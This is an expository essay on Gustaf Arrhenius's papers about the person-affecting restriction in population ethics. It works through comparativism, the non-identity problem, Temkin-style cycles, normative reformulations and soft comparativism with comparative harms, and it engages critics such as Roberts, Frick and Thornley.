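# Gustaf Arrhenius on the person-affecting restriction and the moral status of potential people

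## The problem up to 2003, and three things the restriction can mean

Gustaf Arrhenius is a Swedish moral philosopher, professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and director of the city's Institute for Futures Studies. His main papers on the person-affecting restriction, the principle that an outcome is better than an alternative only when there is somebody for whom it is better, are *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (2003) and *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (2009). He continues this work in papers from 2010 and 2015, some written with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing.

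The papers belong to population ethics. An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, including who ever lives and how well their lives go. A person's welfare is how well her whole life goes for her. It is positive if the life is worth living and negative if the life is worse than neutral. A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when the number of people, their identities and their welfare can all vary. The standard example is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare.

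### The Repugnant Conclusion

Suppose a billion people live excellent lives, each worth 100 units of welfare, for a total of 100 billion. If instead 101 billion people live lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each, the total is 101 billion, so on total utilitarianism the second outcome is better. The same reasoning works for other figures. If n people live at a high level u, and v is any positive level, however low, then more than nu/v people at level v have a greater total. Total utilitarianism therefore implies that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

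The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book that set the terms of the modern debate, though Arrhenius finds the point already in Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century. He also borrows Parfit's picture of what a life barely worth living might be like: assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak. Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, gives a less abstract version, in which ten billion people per generation live short lives whose hardships the good moments barely make up for, when there could have been one billion people living as well as the luckiest do today. (With only ten times as many people, the poor lives would each need more than a tenth of the welfare of the good ones to win on the sum. The Repugnant Conclusion gets its force from the fact that the numbers have no ceiling.)

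Arrhenius asks his readers to hold everything else equal, including promises and rights, so that the two outcomes differ only in welfare. Anyone who thinks welfare matters at all in such a case, utilitarian or not, then has to rank them somehow. In his Toronto thesis, *Population axiology* (2000), he had proved that no population axiology satisfies a set of conditions that each look weak and appealing. One popular diagnosis, which he takes up in 2003, was that the usual theories are too "impersonal". On this view, they add up welfare without accounting for the fact that it has to be good for somebody.

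### Depletion, and "worse for whom?"

Parfit's other famous problem complicates that diagnosis. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) points out that if your parents had not conceived you within about a month of when they did, you would never have existed. Any child they had instead would have grown from a different pair of cells. Large policies change whom people marry and when they conceive, and the effect spreads. Parfit supposes that after a century or two, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even without railways and cars.

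Now suppose a community must choose between depleting certain resources and conserving them. Depletion would bring a slightly higher quality of life for two centuries, then a much lower one for many centuries, although people's lives would remain worth living throughout. Most people see some reason against Depletion, but it is hard to identify anyone for whom it would be worse. A woman born three centuries after Depletion would never have existed under Conservation. If causing people to exist cannot benefit them, Depletion is worse for her only if her life, which is worth living, is worse for her than never having existed, and Parfit argues that it is not. If causing people to exist can benefit them, Depletion benefits her. The same reasoning applies to everyone else alive at that time, so Depletion seems to be worse for nobody. This is the non-identity problem.

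Saying that Depletion is worse for "future people", whoever they turn out to be, doesn't identify anyone for whom it is worse. Parfit makes this point with a smaller case, in which a 14-year-old girl has a child now and gives it a bad start, when by waiting she could have given a different child a better one. The claim that waiting would be better for "her child" uses a phrase that covers any child she might have, so it doesn't pick out anyone who is worse off because she didn't wait. Parfit compares a general who always makes his the winning side, which he may do by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

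Parfit concludes that we should give up the view that what is bad must be bad for someone. He replaces it with the Same Number Quality Claim: if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This handles the case of the girl, and it handles Depletion as long as the numbers match. For cases where the numbers differ, he wanted a wider principle, which he called Theory X and was still looking for. Total utilitarianism is the obvious candidate, but it leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the two problems together still define the controversy over person-affecting ideas.

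### From Narveson to the Slogan

Jan Narveson stated the person-affecting idea clearly in 1967, in an article on utilitarianism and new generations. He argued that a birth increases nobody's happiness, because the child has no earlier or alternative condition to compare with his present bliss. In the 1970s he summarized the view as holding that morality is for making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Jonathan Glover named it the "person affecting restriction" in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977). Larry Temkin, a critic of the view, called it "the Slogan" and argued in 1993 that many arguments in moral philosophy, political theory and welfare economics presuppose it.

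The earlier example shows why people might expect the restriction to remove the paradoxes. If the billion people at 100 units would also exist in the crowded outcome, at 1 unit each, then each of them loses 99 units. The other 100 billion exist only in the crowded outcome, and if coming into existence is no benefit, they gain nothing. The crowded outcome is then worse for a billion people and better for none, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. The restriction also seemed to fit a common belief about having children, that the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create someone while the prospect of a happy one is little or no reason to do so. Arrhenius reports that by 2003 the approach was especially popular in medical ethics, where embryo selection, genetic testing before implantation and assisted reproduction raise the matter in practice.

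The reasoning works only because the well-off billion exist in both outcomes. If a billion different people took their place in the crowded outcome, nobody would lose anything. Arrhenius knew of this difficulty well before 2003. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, a study of the ethics of energy use, Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) examined Narveson's theory at length and found that it gives no clear guidance when the alternatives contain entirely different people. Adding an impersonal principle to rank such alternatives would bring back the old problems. They concluded that the theory "does not solve any problems, it only creates new ones."

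### Three readings

Arrhenius's 2003 paper adds the prior question of what the slogan means. He calls the slogan "terribly vague" and separates three principles that someone who accepts it might have in mind.

The weakest is the Human Good Restriction, which says that two outcomes can differ in value only if they differ in some aspect of human goods. These goods include welfare, the fulfilment of rights and equality of opportunity. The principle excludes the claim that one outcome is better merely because its scenery is more beautiful or its ecosystem is better balanced. G. E. Moore held that a beautiful world without inhabitants is better than an ugly one, and Arrhenius suggests that the restriction may be meant to oppose this kind of view. He finds the principle reasonable, at least when only human populations are in question, and would sensibly extend it to other sentient beings. He also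 thinks that much of the slogan's appeal derives from it. He does not argue at length for this conjecture about other people's intuitions, but it is easy to believe, because someone who agrees that nothing is better unless it is better for people may only be thinking of cases like beauty that no one sees.

If that is why the person-affecting restriction is appealing, its appeal does not help resolve the paradoxes. The welfare of a person who may never exist is as much a human good as anyone else's, and the Human Good Restriction does not require us to count it differently.

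The Personal Good Restriction is stronger than the Human Good Restriction. It requires all moral goods to be features of individuals' lives, and it allows one outcome to be worse than another only if it is worse in regard to such goods. Arrhenius illustrates it with two men, Krister and Erik. In outcome A they are equally happy. In outcome B both are happier than in A, but Krister is happier than Erik. Suppose, for example, that each has 5 units of welfare in A, while Krister has 9 and Erik has 6 in B. An egalitarian may think B is worse in one respect because it contains inequality. A critic can ask whom it is worse for, since even Erik is better off. The Human Good Restriction allows the egalitarian's complaint because the distribution of welfare is an aspect of human goods. The Personal Good Restriction rules it out because the inequality is a relation between the two men, not a feature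 of either life. Arrhenius notes that the philosopher John Broome has suggested how equality might count as a personal good after all. Others welcome the exclusion of equality. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* argues that freedom, rights and virtue can all pass a person-affecting test that equality of outcome fails.

Although the Personal Good Restriction is strong, it too does not distinguish potential people from others. One could add, on separate grounds, that only certain people's personal goods count, but total utilitarians count everybody's and already comply with the restriction. The restriction also allows Depletion to be worse than Conservation, because the people who live later under Depletion have less welfare than those who would have lived under Conservation. That is a difference in personal goods even though no individual is worse off.

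The last reading is the one for which Arrhenius reserves the name Person Affecting Restriction. Here value is comparative, person by person. It has two clauses:

- (a) If A is better than B, then there is at least one individual for whom A is better than B. The same holds for "worse".
- (b) If A is better than B for someone and worse for no one, then A is better than B, and likewise with "better" and "worse" exchanged.

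Clause (a) is a necessary condition and clause (b) a sufficient one. In the 2009 paper, Arrhenius explains that (a) is the restriction itself. He adds (b), a dominance condition, because both supporters and opponents of the view seem to accept it. The 2003 version of (a) also covered "equally as good", which was a slip. If Krister has 10 and Erik 5 in one outcome, and the figures are reversed in the other, most people would call the outcomes equally good, even though they are not equally good for either man. By 2009 he had moved equality into a note, with a condition that allows one person's gain to offset another's loss.

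### People who exist in only one outcome

The comparative restriction is not very controversial when the same people exist in both outcomes. It becomes contentious when some people exist in only one of the two outcomes compared. Arrhenius calls these people "uniquely realisable", a term he takes from Krister Bykvist's 1998 thesis. In this debate, the question of the moral status of potential people is whether and how the welfare of uniquely realisable people counts.

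Total utilitarianism satisfies a condition Arrhenius calls Neutrality. If the people in A and the people in B can be paired one to one, with equal welfare in each pair, then A and B are equally good, whoever the people are. Suppose Anna has 10 units of welfare in A and Peter has 5, while in B Anna has 5 and a third person, Maria, has 10. Anna in A can be paired with Maria in B, and Peter in A with Anna in B, so total utilitarians judge the outcomes equally good. Arrhenius uses "comparativism" for views that reject Neutrality and treat the welfare of uniquely realisable people, those who exist in only one of the outcomes, differently from that of others. On such a view, Anna's loss in B has special importance because only she exists in both outcomes, and A is better. Strict comparativists disregard Peter and Maria, asymmetrical comparativists count such people only if their welfare is negative,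 and soft comparativists count everyone but give more weight to people like Anna.

Writers often conflate comparativism with three other views. Arrhenius distinguishes them using the example of a couple who have a child but could have chosen not to.

| View | Whom it sets apart | The couple's child, while they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who exist now | Not among them |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist, or will exist, whatever anyone chooses | Not among them |
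| Actualism | People who at some time exist in the actual world | Among them |
| Comparativism | People who exist in both of the outcomes compared | Not among them, when the alternative is no child |

The child is therefore both actual and uniquely realisable, and an actualist will count it where a strict comparativist will not. Necessitarianism is closer to comparativism, but they differ once there are three options. For example, the couple might be able to have the child and stay where they are, have the same child and move abroad, or have no child. The child's existence depends on their choice, so it is never a necessary person. Yet it exists in two of the three outcomes, and a comparativist who compares staying with moving will give its welfare full weight.

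Arrhenius does not see how the restriction could lead automatically to comparativism, though some of its defenders write as if it does. Clauses (a) and (b) apply easily to Anna, who exists in both outcomes and is better off in one of them. Peter exists in only one, so the clauses do not fully settle the case until someone establishes what is better or worse for him. Arrhenius says the crux of the matter is whether A can be better for Peter if he exists in A but not in B. The different versions of the restriction come from different answers to that question.

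## The 2003 argument: why people who exist in only one outcome cannot be ignored

One answer is that existence and non-existence cannot be compared in value for a person. On this view, living is neither better nor worse for Peter than never having lived, nor equally good for him. Since Peter exists in A but not in B, neither outcome can be better or worse for him than the other. He therefore cannot be the person clause (a) requires, for whom the better outcome is better, and under clause (b) he cannot block a gain to Anna, however small. The result is strict comparativism, on which anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes does not count in the comparison.

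Arrhenius finds this view at times in the work of the philosopher David Heyd. Heyd wrote in 1988 that how well merely possible people would fare has "no direct moral significance" and is not a question ethics can settle. He proposed to solve the problems of population axiology by rejecting "the logical legitimacy of comparisons" between the welfare of possible populations made up of different people. His reason is that all value is related to human interests, desires and wishes. Arrhenius does not see how the conclusion follows, and he seems right, because the Human Good Restriction also ties value to human interests but does not exclude potential people.

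### Energy policy, bliss and hell

The 2003 test case is an energy policy. If a country adopts it (outcome A), present people will be marginally better off, but the waste will make the lives of future people miserable. If the country doesn't adopt it (outcome B), different people will live in the future, and their lives will be very good. Suppose present people have 51 units of welfare each in A and 50 in B, while future people have −80 each in A and 80 in B. A strict comparativist can consider only the welfare of present people. On this view, A is better for them and worse for nobody, so A is better by clause (b).

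Arrhenius's Bliss or Hell Case of 2009 shows that defenders of the restriction cannot blame this on the added clause (b). In this case, present people are equally well off in both outcomes. One outcome also contains future people with hellish lives, and the other contains the same number of different people with excellent lives. The excellent future is not better for present people, and on the strict view it is not better for anyone else, so by clause (a) alone it cannot be better.

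This verdict is milder than the one about energy, because the strict comparativist only has to deny that the good future is better, not prefer the bad one. But it follows from fewer premises, and she cannot avoid it by adjusting the dominance condition. Arrhenius calls strict comparativism "a distraction" and doubts that anyone has seriously endorsed it.

### The procreation asymmetry

Asymmetrical comparativism is more popular. It rests on the claim that a life with negative welfare is worse for a person than never existing, while a life with positive welfare is not better. It is meant to capture the procreation asymmetry, the common belief that, other things equal, a bad life is a reason against creating someone but a good life is no reason in favour. The view gives the right answer in both cases above because the miserable people now count against the outcomes that contain them.

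Arrhenius then changes the example so that the people in the bad future have lives barely worth living, while the different people in the good future have excellent lives. Present people are again equally well off in both. Nobody has a life worse than nothing, so the asymmetry does not apply, and clause (a) again implies that the good future is not better. This example is close to Parfit's Depletion case. If present people gain even slightly from the bad future, as in the 2003 version, clause (b) implies that the bad future is better.

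Some philosophers accept verdicts like this. Tomi Francis has an argument against doing so, which Elliott Thornley sets out in a forum post, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024). Suppose Adam has 99 and Eve has 100. Swapping their levels, so that Adam has 100 and Eve has 99, gives an equally good outcome. The swapped outcome is better than one in which Adam has 99 and a different person, Steve, has 1, because it is better for Adam and its second person is happier. So Adam at 99 with Eve at 100 is better than Adam at 99 with Steve at 1. But Adam is the only person who exists in both of those outcomes, and he has 99 in each. The argument is awkward for a comparativist because she should accept both premises. The first compares outcomes that differ only in which of the same two people has which level, and the second follows from clause (b).

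Asymmetrical comparativists also have to explain why existing could be worse for a person but not better. The usual argument that it cannot be better comes from the philosopher John Broome. If it were better for a person to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for", so living cannot be better for her.

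Arrhenius points out that the argument applies equally in reverse. If it were worse for someone to exist, then never existing would have been better for her, but then there would have been no one for it to be better for. Heyd accepts this consequence and therefore rejects the asymmetry. In 2003 Arrhenius concluded that such an asymmetry does not seem possible to uphold. In 2009 he claimed more carefully that one cannot uphold it by appealing to Broome's argument, and the reversal shows only this narrower claim. *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, a forthcoming paper, argues more broadly that every natural way of grounding such an asymmetry in what is better or worse for the person fails. After 2009 Arrhenius returned to the question of whether Broome's argument is sound.

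### The cycle

Both kinds of comparativism also face a charge of inconsistency, which Larry Temkin had raised in 1987 with an example similar to this one. There are three equally large groups of people, x, y and z, and three outcomes. The figures are each group's total welfare.

| Outcome | x-people | y-people | z-people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | do not exist | 15 |
| B | do not exist | 10 | 5 | 15 |
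| C | 5 | do not exist | 10 | 15 |

Only the y-people exist in both A and B, and their welfare is 10 in B and 5 in A. B is better for them and worse for nobody, so by clause (b) B is better than A. Only the z-people exist in both B and C, and by the same reasoning C is better than B. By transitivity, C is better than A. But only the x-people exist in both A and C, and their welfare is 10 in A and 5 in C, so A is better than C. The view therefore implies that A is both better and worse than C. Everyone in the example has positive welfare, so the asymmetrical version has the same implication as the strict one. Under total utilitarianism, and any other view that satisfies Neutrality, the three outcomes are equally good.

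The derivation uses the transitivity of "better than", which says that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. A comparativist could reject transitivity. In *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, Ross (2015) reports that Temkin takes the person-affecting idea as a reason to do so, and argues that Temkin's formulations of the idea all face serious problems. Arrhenius thinks rejecting transitivity is too great a sacrifice. He adds that it would not help much, because the energy case and the Bliss or Hell Case contain only two outcomes each, so transitivity plays no part in them.

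Weakening clause (b) also removes the contradiction, but it has a consequence that is hard to believe. On the weaker version, one outcome is better only if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else, and two outcomes that are incomparable for anyone are incomparable overall. Each pair in the cycle involves people who exist in only one of the two outcomes, so the contradiction disappears. But suppose a vast number of people suffer horribly in one outcome, while in the other they all have excellent lives and one extra person does too. The outcomes are incomparable for the extra person, so the revised clause makes them incomparable overall. This goes against the person-affecting idea, since everyone who exists in both outcomes is enormously better off in the second.

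The comparativist might say that outcomes become incomparable only when enough extra people are added. Arrhenius replies that incomparability is implausible however many happy people one adds, and that nobody has explained why the number should matter. He also finds the position a strange hybrid. Strict comparativists ignore uniquely realisable people because no outcome can be better or worse for them. On the hybrid view, these people's welfare still does not count, but their existence alone can make outcomes incomparable.

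A comparativist could go further and give up overall rankings wherever uniquely realisable people are involved. She would then say only that B is better than A for the y-people and that C is better than B for the z-people. In a note to the 2003 paper, Arrhenius calls it "crazy" to hold that the outcomes in the energy case, or in the Repugnant Conclusion, are incomparable. He also points out that this approach is of little use in medicine, where people have to choose.

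*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) gives a more formal objection to views on which adding a person with a certain decent life makes an outcome incomparable with the original. Consider two gambles. In the first, a coin toss decides which one of two possible people will exist. In the second, it decides whether both or neither will. Each person has a one-half chance of existing in either gamble, but the life on offer is slightly better in the first. The first gamble is then better for each person and so, it seems, better overall. Yet on these views neither of its possible results is better than either possible result of the second. Someone who holds such a view must either accept that the first gamble is better anyway or deny that what is better for each person is better overall. The argument is about changes in population size, which the cycle does not involve, but a comparativist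 who finds incomparability wherever there are uniquely realisable people must also find it when population size changes.

### From "better" to "permissible"

Another reply is to restate the restriction in terms of which outcomes we may choose, rather than which are better. Permissibility has no obvious analogue of transitivity, so the contradiction might not arise. Arrhenius formulates such a normative version. It says that choosing an outcome is wrong only if that outcome is worse for someone than some available alternative. It also says that choosing an outcome is wrong if an available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one.

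Applied to the cycle, with existence and non-existence still incomparable, this makes A wrong because the y-people do better in B, B wrong because the z-people do better in C, and C wrong because the x-people do better in A, so we act wrongly whatever we choose. Arrhenius is sceptical of such dilemmas in general, but his objection here does not depend on that. All three choices remain wrong even if everyone in the example has a superb life and the differences are tiny. If the y-people lose almost nothing in A while the z-people in B and the x-people in C lose a great deal, A should be permissible if anything is, but it still counts as wrong.

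The result gets worse if we add a fourth outcome, F, which contains only new people with very low positive welfare. They exist in no other outcome, so F is not worse for anyone than an alternative, and choosing it cannot be wrong. Choosing A, B or C is still wrong. If every option is either wrong or permissible, F is the only permissible choice, and we are obliged to create these people with very low welfare. This seems to me the most damaging reply in this exchange, since the normative version was supposed to be more cautious.

 

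Melinda Roberts, a philosopher at The College of New Jersey, had already tried a normative approach in a theory she called Personalism. On this theory, a choice is wrong if and only if it wrongs someone who does or will exist. A choice does not wrong people who never exist, or people who are at least as well off as they would be under every alternative. It does wrong an existing or future person if there is an alternative in which she would be better off, nobody who would exist in that alternative is better off under the actual choice, and everyone who would exist in that alternative also exists under the actual choice.

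Because of that last condition, Personalism implies no verdict on the cycle. The y-people in A would be better off in B, but B also contains the z-people, who do not exist in A, so the theory does not settle whether choosing A wrongs anyone. The same gap appears in an easier case. Suppose some people could have either barely good lives or excellent ones, and one extra happy person would exist only if they had the excellent lives. Choosing the barely good lives seems plainly wrong, but Personalism does not imply that it is, because of the extra person.

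If Roberts dropped the condition, choosing any of the three options in the cycle would wrong someone, and the dilemma would return. Arrhenius suggests that she instead weigh the harms in each outcome against one another, which would make A, B and C all permissible. He reports that Roberts privately agreed with this verdict.

In *Modal Ethics*, a later draft book, Roberts (2017) defends a principle that fits it. On this principle, which she calls Variabilism, a person's loss matters morally only in an outcome where she exists. Each outcome in the cycle then contains one loss of 5 that counts. The principle also makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on what else is available. Suppose some people have 10, and could have 11 if we also created others with 1. Creating the others looks like an improvement if those are the only options. But if we could instead have given everybody 6, the people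 with 1 suffer an avoidable loss, and the outcome that contains them may not be better.

Critics find it inconsistent that a third option can change how two others compare. Roberts replies that a sufficiently exact description of an outcome includes which alternatives are accessible from it, so the comparisons that seem to contradict each other are about different outcomes. This answers the charge of inconsistency but helps less with the case in which future lives are either excellent or barely worth living. Roberts answers that in the important cases of this kind, there is a further option in which the same people who are badly off would have been better off. If there is no such option, the excellent future is still not better on Roberts's view.

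### Current defences and objections

The most discussed recent defence of the asymmetry is Johann Frick's, first in his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), and then in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Frick rejects the idea that well-being is something to promote, and holds that our reasons to confer it on people are conditional on their existence. He compares these reasons to our reasons for keeping promises. We have no reason to make promises merely in order to keep them, but we do have a reason not to make a promise we cannot keep. Similarly, we have a reason to ensure that any person we create has a life worth living. The only way to comply when her life would unavoidably be miserable is not to create her, but when her life would be happy, we comply equally well whether or not we create her.

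Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, argue that this restates the asymmetry without explaining it. In an earlier version of the paper, in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), they argue that our reason not to create a miserable child must hold even if we never create the child. Some reasons that concern a particular person therefore do not depend on her existence, and Frick needs to explain why the reason to create a happy person is not one of them. They add that his principle about making lives worth living does not imply that there is a reason to create happy people, but does not rule out such a reason either.

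Other defenders let the permissibility of an act depend on who would exist if one performed it. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, test these views on a woman, Wilma, who has 10 units of welfare if she stays childless. She has 12 if she has a child whose life is slightly worse than nothing, at −1. If she first takes a cure, she has 2 and the child has 10. On one such view, an agent must maximize welfare for whoever would exist given the act. Staying childless is then wrong, because Wilma alone would exist and she would be better off with the miserable child. Having the miserable child is also wrong, because the cure would give the two of them 12 in total instead of 11. Wilma must therefore take the cure and have the happy child, which leaves her 8 units worse off than if she stayed childless. As with Arrhenius's outcome F, the availability of wrong options creates an obligation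 that the view was meant to avoid.

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues against every person-affecting view about permissibility. Suppose we can create Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, and wide views require us to create Bobby. Thornley's objection to narrow views adds a third option, in which both exist at level 10.

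- If creating Amy alone at 1 is still permissible, we may choose an option even though another is better for everyone in it, adds only a good life and is perfectly equal.
- If creating both at 10 is permissible, we may leave Bobby with 10 when he could have had 100, for the sake of giving Amy a mediocre life.
- If only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible, then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone.

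Together, the normative restriction that Arrhenius examined and strict comparativism lead to the last of these. They rule out creating Amy alone, because she does better at 10 than at 1, and they rule out creating both Amy and Bobby, because Bobby does better at 100 than at 10.

Wide views face a problem when choices come one after another. Suppose we first decide whether to create Amy at 1, and later whether to create Bobby at 100. Each decision is optional on its own. EJT objects that if we may create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, permissibility depends on something that seems irrelevant. Suppose a lever controls each decision. Pulling both levers in turn would be permissible, but pulling them together would be wrong if someone had tied them to each other. If instead we may never create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we can't tell a friend whether she may have a child without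 knowing about the children she had, or chose not to have, decades ago. The dependence on tied levers seems easier to accept, since many people already think that what we may do depends on which options we have at the time.

Jacob Nebel of Princeton defended a different view in the Parfit Memorial Lecture at Oxford in June 2025. According to the abstract on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's page (*2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, 2025), his view is consistent with, and even appeals to, the goodness of creating happy people. He gives up the asymmetry about what is better and keeps only the one about what morality requires. In Heller's summary (*2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, 2025), an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. It wrongs a person if it leaves her worse off than she would be under some option that is better overall, unless the only way to make her better off would wrong someone whom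 the original act does not wrong.

If we measure overall goodness by the sum of welfare, as Heller does for simplicity, Nebel's proposal handles the cycle easily. A, B and C each total 15, so none is better overall, nobody has a complaint, and all three are permissible. Thornley's case is harder for the proposal. Creating Amy and Bobby at 10 each would wrong Bobby, who could have had 100. That blocks Amy's complaint about being created alone at 1, so creating her at 1 remains permissible even though she and Bobby could both have had 10.

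## The 2009 argument: counting everyone, and counting harm as well

Arrhenius advises Roberts to weigh the harms in each outcome against one another. This is close to a version of soft comparativism that he sets out later in the same paper, in which an outcome's value is its total welfare minus a penalty for what he calls comparative harms, the losses of people who are worse off than they could have been.

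In 2003, Arrhenius credited the idea to the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who had suggested to him in conversation that people who are worse off than they could have been have a legitimate complaint, and that such complaints make an outcome worse. Arrhenius found the proposal interesting but rejected it within two pages. By 2009 he viewed it more favorably, writing that one version "seems to have an advantage over impersonal theories" and defending it against several objections. He still rejected it, because of the same objection as in 2003.

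### What counts as a comparative harm

Under the 2009 principle, a person suffers comparative harm in an outcome if she would have been better off in an available alternative. The comparison is with what was possible, which may differ from what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a doctor who would otherwise have done nothing half-cures a patient when a full cure was available. The patient is better off than if the doctor had done nothing, but she still suffers a comparative harm. The term is technical, and it also applies to someone with a superb life who could have had a very slightly better one, though few people would ordinarily say she was harmed.

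Soft comparativism, which counts everybody but gives some people extra weight, does not follow from the person-affecting restriction. The restriction leads to strict comparativism, to the asymmetrical version or to counting everybody equally. Arrhenius therefore uses the person-affecting idea here to explain when people suffer harm, and no longer to limit when one outcome can be better than another.

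### Two medical programmes

The case in favour of the view comes from Parfit. Some pregnant women have a condition, J, that will give their child a disability unless they receive a simple treatment. Other women have an untreatable condition, K, that will give the same disability to any child they conceive now, but K disappears after two months. There is money for only one of two testing programmes. Pregnancy testing would find women with J so that they could be treated, and 1,000 children would be born without the disability they would otherwise have had. Preconception testing would find women with K so that they could be advised to wait, and 1,000 children without the disability would be born instead of 1,000 different children with it.

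Parfit thinks the programmes are equally good, and total utilitarians must agree. Suppose a life with the disability is worth 8 units and a life without it 10. Under either programme, 1,000 children have 10 and 1,000 have 8, for a total of 18,000. But if we choose preconception testing, the children of the women with J have 8 when they could have had 10, a combined loss of 2,000. If we choose pregnancy testing, the disabled children are those of the women with K, who would never have existed under the other programme, so these children have lost nothing. If we give harm full weight and subtract these losses from the totals, pregnancy testing scores 18,000 and preconception testing 16,000.

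This counts in favour of soft comparativism only for people who share the intuition. Parfit doesn't, and Arrhenius reported in the 2003 paper that many would side with Parfit. In 2009 Arrhenius listed the case among those where total utilitarianism "seems to give the wrong answers".

### Out of the cycle

Arrhenius avoids the three-outcome cycle that defeated the stricter views by giving each outcome a single numerical value, since numbers cannot form a cycle. He measures each person's loss against the best she could have had in any available outcome. If the outcomes were instead compared in pairs, A would be worse than B, because the two are equal in welfare but the y-people do worse in A, and the same reasoning would apply to the other pairs in the cycle. In each of the three outcomes, one group has 10, another has 5, and the group with 5 could have had 10. Each outcome therefore scores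 15 − 5 = 10, and the three are equally good. (The 2003 paper mistakenly gives the total before the penalty as 10, which the 2009 paper corrects to 15.)

The view also gives the right answer in the Bliss or Hell Case and the energy case, because it counts future people's happiness or misery in full, and this far outweighs any small loss to present people.

### A better outcome that ranks lower

Soft comparativism can also rank an outcome below another in which everyone is worse off. Consider three outcomes with equally many people. In A the x-people have a total of 10, in B the same people have 6, and in C different people, the y-people, have 5. The x-people in B could have had 10, so B scores 6 − 4 = 2. Nobody in C could have been better off, so C scores 5. C therefore ranks above B, though everyone in B is better off than everyone in C. This happens whenever the harm in B (here 4) is greater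 than B's welfare advantage over C (here 1).

Arrhenius called this "very counterintuitive" in 2003 and "a bit counterintuitive" in 2009. In the later paper he lets the comparativist reply that she cares about two things and will sometimes give up welfare to avoid harm, just as someone who cares about desert will sometimes give up welfare to give people what they deserve. The reply is fair, but in making it she concedes that her view is no longer person-affecting in the original sense, at least if coming into existence cannot be better for the y-people, because then C is better than B without being better for anyone.

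As long as we can bring about A for certain, nobody needs to choose between B and C. But suppose an attempt at A has only a one-in-ten chance of success and otherwise produces C, while we can bring about B or C for certain. If we ought to choose the best outcome, the remote possibility of A makes it wrong to choose B. We could multiply the harm by the chance of success, so that B scores 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 and ranks above C. With an even chance of success, however, B scores 6 − 2 = 4 and again ranks below C.

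Arrhenius prefers to define harm by expected welfare. The x-people can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 if we try for A and 6 if we choose B, so choosing B does not harm them. (His own example gives B a total of 8.) On this definition, trying for A harms the x-people even if we succeed and they end up with 10 instead of 6. He suggests that the comparativist can accept this because the attempt exposed them to "a risk of getting nothing", and he sets the matter aside as part of an old dispute about actual and expected results.

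That may be too quick. The figure of 1 depends on assigning the x-people zero welfare in C, where they do not exist. Arrhenius objects elsewhere in the paper when Roberts assigns a welfare level to people who do not exist. If we average only over results in which the x-people exist, their expected welfare from attempting A is 10, and choosing B harms them after all.

### When the options change

John Broome raised a different worry with Arrhenius, that the ranking of two outcomes depends on what else is available. We can add to the cycle a fourth outcome, D, which contains only the x-people, with 15.

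| Outcome | Welfare | Loss against the best available | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x 10, y 5 | x 5, y 5 | 5 |
| B | y 10, z 5 | z 5 | 10 |
| C | z 10, x 5 | x 10 | 5 |
| D | x 15 | none | 15 |

Arrhenius says that C now ranks below both A and B, because the x-people lose most in C. He overlooks that they also lose in A. If we add up the losses, A and C tie. His ranking would hold if one large loss mattered more than two losses of half the size. His point about dependence holds in either case, since A, B and C were equal before D appeared.

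Ranking C as both equal to B and worse than B looks absurd. Arrhenius replies, as Roberts does, that C with D available is a different outcome from C without D. Broome also objected that we never know all our options and so can never trust the ranking. Arrhenius answers that this problem arises for every theory on which we should choose the best option, and that a theory can be an account of what makes outcomes better without being a method for everyday decisions.

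These replies deal with consistency, but the dependence on which options are available can still be implausible. In an undated manuscript, *How much life does a man need?*, Gregory Lewis supposes that one person could exist alone with a welfare of 10. In each of three alternatives she has 11 and the same three extra people also exist, one with 10 and two with 1. The alternatives differ only in which of the three gets the 10. Leaving her alone scores 10 − 1 = 9, because she could have had 11. If only one alternative is available, it scores 23 and is better than leaving her alone. If all three are available, each scores 23 − 18 = 5, because two people could have had 9 more. Adding two options that are just as good as the first therefore makes the first worse than leaving her alone.

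Each further person and option of this kind lowers the scores by another 8. With enough of them, even a population in misery ranks higher, provided it contains none of the same people. Lewis tries measuring harm against a person's average welfare across the outcomes in which she exists, which gives a sensible ranking in this case. But he constructs a larger example in which that version ranks a total of 109 above a total of 198. Arrhenius's replies to Broome don't help with results like these.

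### How much should harm weigh?

Arrhenius gives most weight to an older problem, the Repugnant Conclusion. When the available populations have no members in common, nobody suffers comparative harm, so soft comparativism ranks them by total welfare. It therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion for distant futures, just as total utilitarianism does. Each alternative way of combining welfare has its own problems. Averaging, for example, can make it better to add miserable people than happy ones.

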